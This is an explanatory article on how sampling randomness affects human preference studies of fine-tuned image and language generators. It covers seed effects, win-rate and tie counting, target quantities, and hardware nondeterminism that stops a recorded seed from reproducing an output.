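# Controlling sampling randomness in human evaluations of fine-tuned generative models

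## What a human comparison of two generators measures

A generative model is a program that produces new images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most use random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different result on each run. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, so that people like its outputs better or find that it follows instructions more closely. The result is called an aligned model. To learn whether the fine-tuning worked, researchers show human raters outputs from the aligned model beside outputs from a baseline, usually the same model before fine-tuning, and count which ones the raters prefer. Because the raters judge only a few random samples of the many outputs each model could have given, a sound comparison has to separate chance differences between the samples from the difference between the models.

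In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed the usual design. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, and compared it with the original on 60 prompts, 15 each for anime, concept art, paintings and photographs. Eighteen raters saw two images per prompt, one from each model, in random order, and answered the question "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?" A prompt counted as a win for the fine-tuned model if most raters chose its image, as a tie if the votes split evenly, and otherwise as a loss. The fine-tuned model won 73.33% of the anime prompts and the same share of the concept-art prompts.

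In a category of 15 prompts, a 73.33% win rate means 11 wins. If two of those wins had been losses, the rate would have been 60%, and chance could have changed those results at several points in the comparison.

The choice of prompts is one source of randomness. Chen and colleagues drew their 60 prompts at random from a larger collection, and another 60 might have suited the original model better. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested this effect by repeatedly drawing small sets of prompts from 1,000 image captions that people had already rated. The ranking of four image models could change from one small set to the next.

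The sampled images are another source of variation. The description of the study by Chen and colleagues implies that raters saw one image from each model per prompt, and it doesn't say how the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, was chosen. A different seed would have produced a different image, perhaps a better one. For the automatic scores in the same paper, the team averaged results over five images per prompt expressly to reduce this variation. Adding raters would not reduce it, because a thousand people comparing the same two images would show which image people prefer, but not which model tends to make better ones.

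Raters differ too. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of a small set of images. In small subsets of those ratings, generated images occasionally scored higher than real photographs for how well they matched the caption, although the photographs scored higher in the full set. Finally, a second training run would have produced a somewhat different fine-tuned model, because training usually takes the data in random order and often starts some of the model's values at random.

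### From a seed to an output

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for its training. The training program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The step t sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture, from pure image at t = 0 to pure noise at the last step. A neural network receives the mixture, the step and the prompt, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to gradually remove the noise.

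Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to a closely related family, the flow-matching models. Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025), in *FOCUS*, describe how these work, with time running the other way, from noise at t = 0 to image at t = 1. The network has learned a velocity v for every point on the route, and the program follows it in small steps of size h:

X_{t+h} = X_t + h · v(X_t, t)

In this basic form, the starting noise is the only random input, so it determines the image once the prompt, model and settings are fixed.

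The seed therefore acts mainly through the starting noise. Some samplers (the procedures that carry out the steps) also add fresh noise between steps, and the seed fixes that noise too, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) explains. Models that produce an image in a single step use only the starting noise. The same paper describes a small test in which switching seeds partway through a 40-step run caused no visible change in the image. The test used the DDIM sampler, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise, so the result may not hold for samplers that do.

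A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a cycle. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a marker that ends the answer. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so two answers that first differ at the third word may reach different conclusions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who unknowingly compares two identical copies of one model. On some prompts one copy will answer correctly and the other will not, and the evaluator may need many answers to be confident that the two are equally good.

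Temperature controls how often these draws pick less probable tokens. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they have about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always takes the most probable token. The seed then has no effect on the choice of tokens, but the study no longer evaluates the answers people receive when they use a chatbot at T = 1.

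### What fine-tuning does to the model

Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary training on chosen examples, such as well-written answers or attractive images, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. The method does not require comparisons between better and worse outputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people choosing between pairs of outputs. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The generator produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original version.

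Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model. For diffusion models, computing the probability of a whole chain of denoising steps is intractable. Pham and colleagues explain that Diffusion-DPO, the version for images, instead compares how well the new model and the frozen copy predict the noise in each of the two images at single steps. Chen and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO in the second of their two training stages, with 512 pairs. Each pair consisted of a professional photograph and a copy in which a weaker model had redrawn the most eye-catching region.

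Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of a vast number of possible outputs at once, whichever method developers choose. Comparing one image from before fine-tuning with one from after it shows very little of that shift.

### Ratings, choices and ties

On a rating scale, a rater scores one output at a time, for instance from 1 to 5 for how well an image matches its prompt. In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two outputs and picks one. Otani and colleagues preferred ratings because an image can win a side-by-side choice just because its rival is weak, and because baselines soon go out of date. They concede that choosing is easier for raters and gives more consistent results. Ratings also depend heavily on wording. When the team replaced a general question about image quality with a question about whether the picture looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one, agreement between raters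 rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two formats can be used together. *Draw and Tell* (2026) combines scores from 0 to 5 for single images with forced choices between pairs, although its judges are AI models, not people. The side-by-side choice is the natural format when the question is only whether an aligned model beats a particular baseline, but a win does not prove that the winner is good.

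Raters often have no preference, so a study must decide whether to allow ties. *PG-MAP* (2026) gave raters a "can't tell" option. *PreviewDiff* (2026) did not allow ties, because the images often looked so alike in style that raters would have declared many. If undecided raters have to choose and do so at random, their votes pull the result towards 50%.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's output is preferred, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated. Pham and colleagues had about 20 raters compare their model with a conventional DPO model on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. For how well the images followed the prompt, they report a win rate of 53.4%, which excludes the 49.8% of judgements that were ties. Out of every 100 judgements, roughly 27 favoured the new model, 23 favoured the other and 50 favoured neither. If each tie counts as half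 a win, the win rate is 51.7%. The net preference, which is wins minus losses as a share of all judgements, is +3.4 percentage points. All three figures come from the same votes, but 53.4% sounds like a larger advantage than a lead of 3 or 4 votes in 100.

Whether votes are counted by prompt or by judgement matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote on each prompt, following the protocol of *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), while *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) counts every judgement. If 18 raters split ten to eight for the aligned model on every prompt, its win rate is 56% when counted by judgement and 100% when counted by prompt.

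A reported win rate should also name the opponent. Bill and colleagues report 57% for their fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 39% for the base model, but these figures pool comparisons among five variants, so neither compares the two models directly.

### Three target quantities

Even a carefully counted win rate is only an estimate, and readers need to know what it estimates. The target quantity is exactly what a study sets out to estimate, including the prompts, sampling settings and people it is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards institute published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same average score can estimate both, but the second estimate is less certain because it must allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ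 significantly on the test but not on the wider population. The report deals with automatically scored tests, but a human study with 60 prompts must also choose whether to estimate the win rate on those prompts or on the wider population of similar prompts.

Three further targets are easy to confuse in comparisons of generators. The first is the quality of a typical single output, which matters to a person who types a prompt once and uses whatever comes back. It is measured by the chance that a random sample from the aligned model beats a random sample from the baseline, averaged over prompts and people. A study with one unselected image per model and prompt gives a rough estimate of this chance.

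An illustrator who generates a dozen images and keeps one cares about the best output after several tries. A model can get better at producing a good single output while its best output after several tries gets worse. The clearest evidence comes from language models on reasoning problems with automatically scored answers. Researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised success on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 tries fell. This reversal doesn't always happen. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that, on one set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller base model overtook its tuned version as the number of tries grew, but the larger one never did. In *Curriculum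 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), targeted help on problems at the edge of the model's ability improved success within 256 tries more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did. It is uncertain how far these results apply to pictures, where a user's taste replaces the automatic check.

A developer deciding how to train the next model needs to know the effect of the training method, and one trained model is weak evidence of that effect. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the "artifact", a single trained model, from the "procedure" that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, with different random starting values and data orders, so researchers could average over the runs and make claims about the procedure. They studied a model's initial training, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning.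 Collecting more judgements on one fine-tuned model cannot show how much the next training run would differ.

An invented example shows that the winner can depend on how many samples are drawn from each model. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and raters always prefer the better output. The baseline scores 9 on 30% of its samples and 5 on the rest, while the aligned model always scores 7. With one sample from each, the aligned model wins whenever the baseline scores 5, which is 70% of the time. If a user instead draws four samples from each model and keeps the best, the aligned model wins only when none of the baseline's samples scores 9, which has probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With two samples from each, the baseline already wins 51% of the time.

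Suppose next that the developers repeat the fine-tuning to get five models. Three always score 7 and two always score 4. The stronger three win 70% of their comparisons and the weaker two lose all of theirs, so the method's average win rate is three-fifths of 70%, or 42%.

| Target quantity | What the raters compare | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single output | One sample from each model | 70% |
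| Best output after four tries | The best of four samples from each model | 24% |
| Effect of the training method | One sample from each model, averaged over five training runs | 42% |

A study that tests one of the three good models with one sample per prompt will get a result near 70%. That figure is correct for people who take the first image they get, but it would mislead the illustrator and the developer who plans to use the method again. Adding prompts or raters would only bring the result closer to 70%.

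## How much the choice of seed changes the outputs

Some of the variation between an image generator's samples comes from a seed having similar effects across different prompts. The largest measurements of this effect come from models released in 2022 and 2023, which newer models have since surpassed.

### A thousand seeds on two older models

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* describes a study of 1,024 seeds, numbered 0 to 1,023, in two image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the single-step SDXL Turbo. The researchers wrote or collected 22,512 prompts, most of them detailed captions of ordinary photographs. They generated an image for every combination of model, prompt and seed, about 46 million in total. Within each model, all images with the same seed started from the same noise, whatever the prompt.

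To compare the seeds, the researchers calculated a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for each one. A neural network trained to recognise objects turns every image into a long list of numbers describing its features. The FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ (which records how the features vary together) for a set of real images, r, and a set of generated ones, g:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

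Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The FID scores a whole set of images without using the prompts, so it cannot predict which of two images a person would prefer.

With 10,000 images per seed, the best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 (number 469) had an FID of 21.60 and the worst (number 696) had 31.97. Chance does not explain the differences between seeds, because their order stayed much the same on a second set of 10,000 prompts. The order also held on new prompts when the measure was HPS v2, a scoring model trained on people's choices between images.

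Some effects of the seed are easy to see. A few seeds gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 greyscale images on many different prompts, and others added borders. Seed 0, a common default, occasionally produced a thick dark border on the left side. With the same seed, a horse or a bowl also tended to keep its position and size when the researchers changed only the adjective in the prompt. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the 1,024 seeds had produced an image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both models, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. They could not tell which features the classifier used, so much of the seed's effect may be invisible to a rater.

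Two randomly chosen seeds would usually differ by much less than ten FID points. The gap is that large because it separates the highest and lowest of 1,024 scores, and the extremes of so many scores lie far apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, their full range should be about 6.5 standard deviations, while two randomly chosen seeds differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. A range of 10.4 points would then correspond to an average difference of about 1.8 points between two seeds.

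Choosing good seeds also helped only slightly. The researchers picked 65 seeds that ranked in the top quarter on both FID and HPS v2. On new prompts, this pool gave an FID of 19.05, against 19.33 for random seeds. The best single seed did worse, at 21.60, probably because 10,000 images that start from the same noise resemble each other more than real photographs do. Part of the FID gap between single seeds may therefore reflect a lack of variety, which a rater who sees one image per prompt would hardly notice.

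### Seeds that help a model count

The seed can matter more when a prompt requires a particular arrangement of objects. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of one kind in various settings. They generated 480 images from each of five seeds and used an AI model to count the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of its images, and the others in 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%. If the five seeds were equally good, differences this large would arise about once in 8,000 experiments.

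One seed accounts for most of that result. The other four are within 3.6 points of each other, which is about what chance would produce with 480 images each. The advantage seemed to extend to new kinds of objects, where the top seed scored 38.3% and the bottom seed 17.5%, although this test used only 120 images.

Li and colleagues traced the effect to layout. When they prompted for two objects, images from seed 50 tended to show them side by side along a diagonal, with plenty of room, and 14 of 16 images were correct. Images from seed 23 often had the objects squeezed into a small area, and only 3 of 16 were correct.

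The team then tested 100 seeds and kept the three best for each number of objects from two to six. Using only these seeds raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on new prompts from 37.5% to 43.0%, with no change to the model. Fine-tuning the model on its own images from random seeds raised accuracy to 41.8%. For PixArt-α, another image generator, using only the best seeds raised accuracy from 34.3% to 40.3%, while the same kind of fine-tuning raised it to only 35.0%.

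In both models, the choice of seeds made more difference than the fine-tuning did. A study that used good seeds for the baseline and ordinary ones for the fine-tuned model could wrongly rank the baseline higher. The risk depends on the prompts. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, reliable seeds raised accuracy from 43.3% to 62.5% on prompts for three objects, but lowered it slightly, from 75.0% to 73.3%, on prompts for two.

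### An early test with human raters

These measurements all rely on automatic scoring, but Liu and Chilton (2021) used human raters in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They generated images with VQGAN+CLIP, an older system that starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to match the prompt more closely. They combined 12 subjects with 12 artistic styles and generated nine images for each combination, each with a different seed. Two raters saw each set of nine in a shuffled grid and marked any image that was significantly better or worse than the rest.

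Liu and Chilton found a statistically significant number of marked images (p < 0.01), although they had expected no seed to stand out. The result of a parallel test with nine rewordings of each prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). They advised users to try several seeds before giving up on a prompt.

The result is weak evidence because agreement between the two raters was only 0.13, little better than chance, and people asked to look for outliers may mark some in any grid. The raters also compared images within each prompt, so the experiment could not show whether any seed was better across prompts.

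### Repeat runs on newer models

*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) argues that seeds still matter in newer models such as Hunyuan DiT and Stable Diffusion 3, but that the damage is harder to notice at first glance. A bad seed now tends to produce an attractive picture with a misplaced object or a malformed part.

Their automatic scores only partly support this claim. Their method runs the first few steps for many seeds and keeps those for which the network's attention to the main subject is strongest. On one set of prompts, this raised the average ImageReward, an automatic preference score, from 0.01 to 0.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the average for Hunyuan DiT stayed at 0.81. Seeds may matter less in the newer model, or this way of choosing them may not suit it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a rival method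 listed as Golden raised ImageReward from 1.04 to 1.13 but lowered PickScore, another automatic preference score, from 22.22 to 22.02.

Average scores over a whole benchmark change little when researchers repeat the test with new seeds. In *WISE*, Niu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 prompts that require general knowledge, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". They repeated the test with five seeds, and an AI judge scored the images from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of a model's average score across seeds was below 0.01 for every model except FLUX.1-schnell, which had 0.023. Eight models kept the same rank with every seed. The three that changed places had similar mean scores, between 0.34 and 0.36.

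Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, also used five seeds, with more than 1,000 prompts. They tested a method that rewrites a user's prompt so that the generator leaves less out. With the model FLUX.1-dev, rewriting raised the automatic accuracy score from 79.7% to 84.3%, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.21 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call the seed's influence negligible, arguing that a thousand prompts average it out and that seeds affect layout more than content. The second argument is doubtful for prompts that specify a number or a position, since Li and colleagues found that the layout could determine whether the content was right.

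The most recent models behave similarly. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran nine generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-Pro, three times on the same 200 prompts for posters, slides and other images full of text. An automatic scorer rated the lettering out of 100. Each model's best and worst runs differed by between 0.35 and 4.37 points. Only two pairs changed places in the ranking, GPT-Image-2 with Nano-Banana-Pro at the top and Boogu Turbo with Qwen-Image at the bottom.

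Of two related models, Boogu Base scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than Boogu Turbo in every run, even though both scores changed between runs. Base fell from 82.85 in the first run to 78.48 in the third, and Turbo fell from 81.66 to 77.89. The difference between two related models can thus vary less than either model's score, which matters when comparing a fine-tuned model with its own baseline.

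In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) tested four models with three seeds on 1,000 photo captions. Of their three automatic measures, VQAScore ranked the models in the same order every time, but the rankings by CLIPScore and DSGScore changed with the seed. They argue that close scores don't fully explain the changes, because with one seed the CLIPScore gap was 0.13 for a pair that changed order under another seed and 0.10 for a pair that never did. Averaged over all three seeds, however, the gaps were about 0.05 and 0.12, so the pair that changed order did have the closer scores.

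Zhang and Wan also found that the automatic scorers are unstable. When they raised nearly every colour value in an image by one step out of 255, a change too small to see, the DSGScore moved by 3.09 points on average. Some of the apparent effect of seeds on automatic scores may therefore come from the scorer's instability, which would not affect human raters.

### General and prompt-specific effects

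The large effects in the seed experiments and the small ones in benchmark averages are compatible, because a seed can affect an image in two ways. It may have a general effect, making images better or worse on most prompts, as a seed that often adds a border would. It may also have a prompt-specific effect: the same noise happens to suit a lighthouse and spoil a bicycle. A simple model separates them. The score Y of the image for prompt p and seed s is

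Y_ps = m + a_p + b_s + c_ps

Here m is the model's average score and a_p is the effect of an easy or hard prompt. The term b_s is the seed's general effect, and c_ps is its effect on that prompt alone. Let σ_b and σ_c be the standard deviations of the two seed effects. When a study averages over P prompts, the variance due to seeds is

- σ_b² + σ_c²/P with one seed for every prompt
- (σ_b² + σ_c²)/P with a new random seed for each prompt

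More prompts shrink the prompt-specific part in both cases. They shrink the general part only if the seed changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that the general effect has a standard deviation of 2 points and that the prompt-specific effect has one of 20. The seeds alone then give the average score these standard deviations:

| Number of prompts | One seed for every prompt | A new seed for each prompt |
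|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Changing the seed hardly matters with 15 prompts, but with 10,000, a study that keeps one seed has ten times the seed error of one that varies it. The study of 1,024 seeds used 10,000 prompts per seed, so it could detect general seed effects that a small study could not distinguish from prompt-specific ones.

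The stable benchmark results suggest that general effects are small in most newer models, at least on the scores those benchmarks use. They do not rule out an occasional unusual seed like the one Li and colleagues found. With only five seeds, the measured standard deviation is rough, and the true value could be nearly three times as large. A benchmark can also use "seed 42" in two ways. If the program resets the random number generator before each image, every prompt gets the same noise. If it sets the seed once at the start, each prompt gets different noise, and the general effect averages out across prompts along with the seed's other effects.

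A ranking that is stable across seeds with 1,000 prompts can change with the seed in a human study with 60. In the results of Niu and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev ranked above Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with all five seeds, by an average of 0.0185. If the variation between seeds were entirely prompt-specific, it would be about four times as large with 60 prompts. The standard deviation of the difference between the two models would then be about 0.042, more than twice the average gap. Assuming that the two models vary independently, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would come out ahead in about a third of such studies because of the seeds alone.

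### Human studies on a single seed

A general seed effect distorts a comparison of two models only to the extent that it differs between them. Giving both models the same seed can remove the part of the effect they share. But fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a given pattern of noise, and using the same seed doesn't remove that difference.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest how this could happen. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images from reliable seeds to teach it to produce good layouts whatever the seed, and its accuracy rose to 48.5%. Suppose such a model arranges the objects correctly on 45% of prompts with any seed, while its baseline does so on 40% with a good seed and 20% with a bad one. The fine-tuned model's advantage will be 5 points in a study that uses only the good seed and 25 points in one that uses only the bad seed.

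*FOCUS* covers the kind of prompt where this risk is greatest. Bill and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 to keep several subjects separate in prompts such as "A dachshund and a corgi sitting together on a cozy rug", and checked the results with automatic scores and a human preference study. Success on such prompts depends partly on where the model places each subject, and they cite an earlier method that uses the layout already present in the starting noise.

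If a study compared two models using only images generated from seed 0, its win rate would describe the models at that seed. The win rate might be close to the average over all seeds, but the study could not show this. Using a different random seed for each prompt would avoid the problem without requiring more images or judgements. The researchers would have to fix the seeds before looking at the images, because choosing favourable ones afterwards would introduce a separate bias.

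### Repeated answers from a language model

The experiments above all concern images. In a language model, a fixed seed also produces a fixed sequence of random numbers, but the effect of each number depends on the text so far. The same number may select "however" in one answer and "seven" in another. We therefore have less reason to expect a seed to affect text consistently across prompts, the way it affects borders and layouts in images. The seed can still change the answer to a particular prompt, and researchers can measure how much by sampling several answers to that prompt.

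The variation can be large even when nothing about the model changes. Suppose a language model always gives an acceptable answer to 30 of 60 prompts and gives one half the time on the other 30, so its true acceptable rate is 75%. If raters see one answer per prompt, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points from sampling alone. For the two identical copies that Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagined, the difference between the measured rates would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

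Sampling four answers per prompt from each copy would halve that figure to 3.2 points. Sampling one answer per prompt from each copy, but on 1,000 prompts with the same mix, would reduce it to 1.6. All the variation in this example comes from the 30 prompts on which the model is inconsistent, so sampling more answers to the other 30 would not reduce it. Answers to open-ended requests can also differ in tone, length and detail even when all of them are acceptable, and raters who choose between two answers will respond to those differences.

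## Why a recorded seed may not reproduce an output

The same model, prompt and seed can produce a different image or text when the model runs on another graphics processor (GPU) or handles more requests at once. The seed still fixes the random numbers, but the arithmetic that follows can round differently. Other researchers may therefore be unable to regenerate the outputs that a study's raters judged, even if the study recorded its seeds and settings.

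### How rounding changes an output

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

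A GPU speeds up a long sum by splitting it into parts, adding up each part separately and combining the results. The fastest split depends on how much work arrives at once. Software that serves a model usually groups requests into batches, and it may split the same sum differently when the batch size changes. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it, which no single user can see or control.

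In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the changing order to the timing of the GPU's parallel threads, which would make even an exact repeat unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation for language models. It multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

A recorded seed may also fail to reproduce an output on a different GPU. Software often uses a different procedure for the same sum when the GPU changes, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The specialised circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one GPU generation to the next.

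The number format determines the size of the rounding errors. Most generators run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. The 16-bit format bf16 stores 7 binary digits of a number's fraction and fp16 stores 10, while the 32-bit format fp32 stores 23. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Over 32,640 token choices, processing 32 sequences together instead of one at a time changed the top-scoring token 320 times in bf16, 45 times in fp16 and never in fp32.

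These small differences can grow during generation, because each new token or denoising step builds on the earlier ones.

### Six image models, alone and in batches

*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on images. The study tested six models on three types of GPU (RTX A6000, RTX 6000 Ada and H100 NVL) and in four number formats, including the 8-bit formats int8 and fp8, although not in every combination. For each prompt, the researchers generated an image on its own and then again in a batch, usually of eight, with the same seed and starting noise. When they repeated a run exactly, with the same batch and GPU, every pixel was identical, so the differences between solo and batched images did not come from random variation between runs.

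The team compared each batched image with its solo version using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The table gives the average scores for small sets of prompts and for sets of 100.

| Model | Format | SSIM, sets of 8 or 10 prompts | SSIM, sets of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | fp16 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| SDXL | bf16 | 0.878 | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | bf16 | 0.894 | 0.875 |
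| Qwen-Image-2.1 | fp8 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | bf16 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | int8 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | fp8 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| HiDream-O1 | bf16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HiDream-O1 | int8 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HiDream-O1 | fp8 | 0.748 | 0.686 |
| Emu3.5 | bf16 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| Emu3.5 | int8 | 0.551 | 0.597 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, sampled | bf16 | 0.261 | 0.400 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, greedy | bf16 | 0.229 | 0.418 |

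Batching changed every image except HiDream-O1's in bf16 and int8, which matched their solo versions pixel for pixel, even in batches of 32. The changes in FLUX 3 Klein's bf16 and int8 images were too small to see.

The two models with the lowest scores, Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro-7B, generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Conde and colleagues hypothesize that one changed token alters all the later ones, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step and may even out small errors.

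A low SSIM means that two images differ, not that one is worse. In most cases the batched image was just as valid as the solo one. The clearest exception was a scoreboard that Qwen-Image-2.1 generated in bf16. Its digits were correct when the model generated the image alone, but wrong or corrupted in a batch. The same model drew another prompt's diagonal red and cream stripes correctly when it generated the image alone, but drew a crosshatch instead in a batch of eight (SSIM 0.228). In fp16, batching left the stripes almost unchanged (0.997).

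Many of the prompts were for fine patterns or digits, where small numerical changes are most likely to show, so the averages may overstate the effect on everyday prompts.

Whether images were generated in a batch mattered more than the size of the batch. For Qwen-Image-2.1 in bf16, the score fell only from 0.875 to 0.853 as the batch grew from 8 to 32. In a small test with Janus-Pro-7B, the team kept four target prompts and changed the other prompts in the batch, and the target images were identical each time.

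Changing the GPU altered every image in the matched comparisons, even for models that batching barely affected. FLUX 3 Klein's solo images in bf16 had an average SSIM of only 0.699 between an RTX A6000 and an RTX 6000 Ada. The average for HiDream-O1, in a newer software setup, was 0.913. Qwen-Image-2.1's images, by contrast, differed less between GPUs (0.970) than between solo and batched runs on either GPU (about 0.90). Generating images one at a time removes the effect of batching, but the images may still change on another GPU.

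### Language models under greedy decoding

The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so any variation between answers to the same prompt must come from the computation. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the next token, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens in 992 answers and New York City in 8.

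Two runs diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. In one fp16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of choices where the two leading scores were closest.

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, answers differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics test in bf16, but on only 2.2% in fp32. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its bf16 accuracy across setups was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, which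 a human rater would notice. Two models that do not reason at such length had standard deviations in accuracy below 2 points.

The effect on final answers can be much smaller. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server and found different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

A quick check can miss the effect of batching. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch settings. The answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 copies but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens, but altered more than half of the score gaps at 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16.

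Setting a seed at a higher temperature does not guarantee the same output. *CoRun* (2026) notes that a language model can produce different text for the same prompt even when the sampling settings and seed are fixed. A small change in the token probabilities can change which token the same random number selects.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by replacing the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

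The new kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, instead of 26. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, now offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* avoids special kernels by controlling the shape of the batch in which each request runs. The slowdown matters to a company serving millions of users, but a human study needs only a few hundred or a few thousand outputs and can usually tolerate it.

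Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same output on different hardware. Cooper and colleagues point out that results from the Thinking Machines kernels still depend on the type of GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that outputs can change with the number of GPUs that share a model. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that gave identical results on three generations of GPU, but those kernels cover only the model's linear layers, which account for most of the computation.

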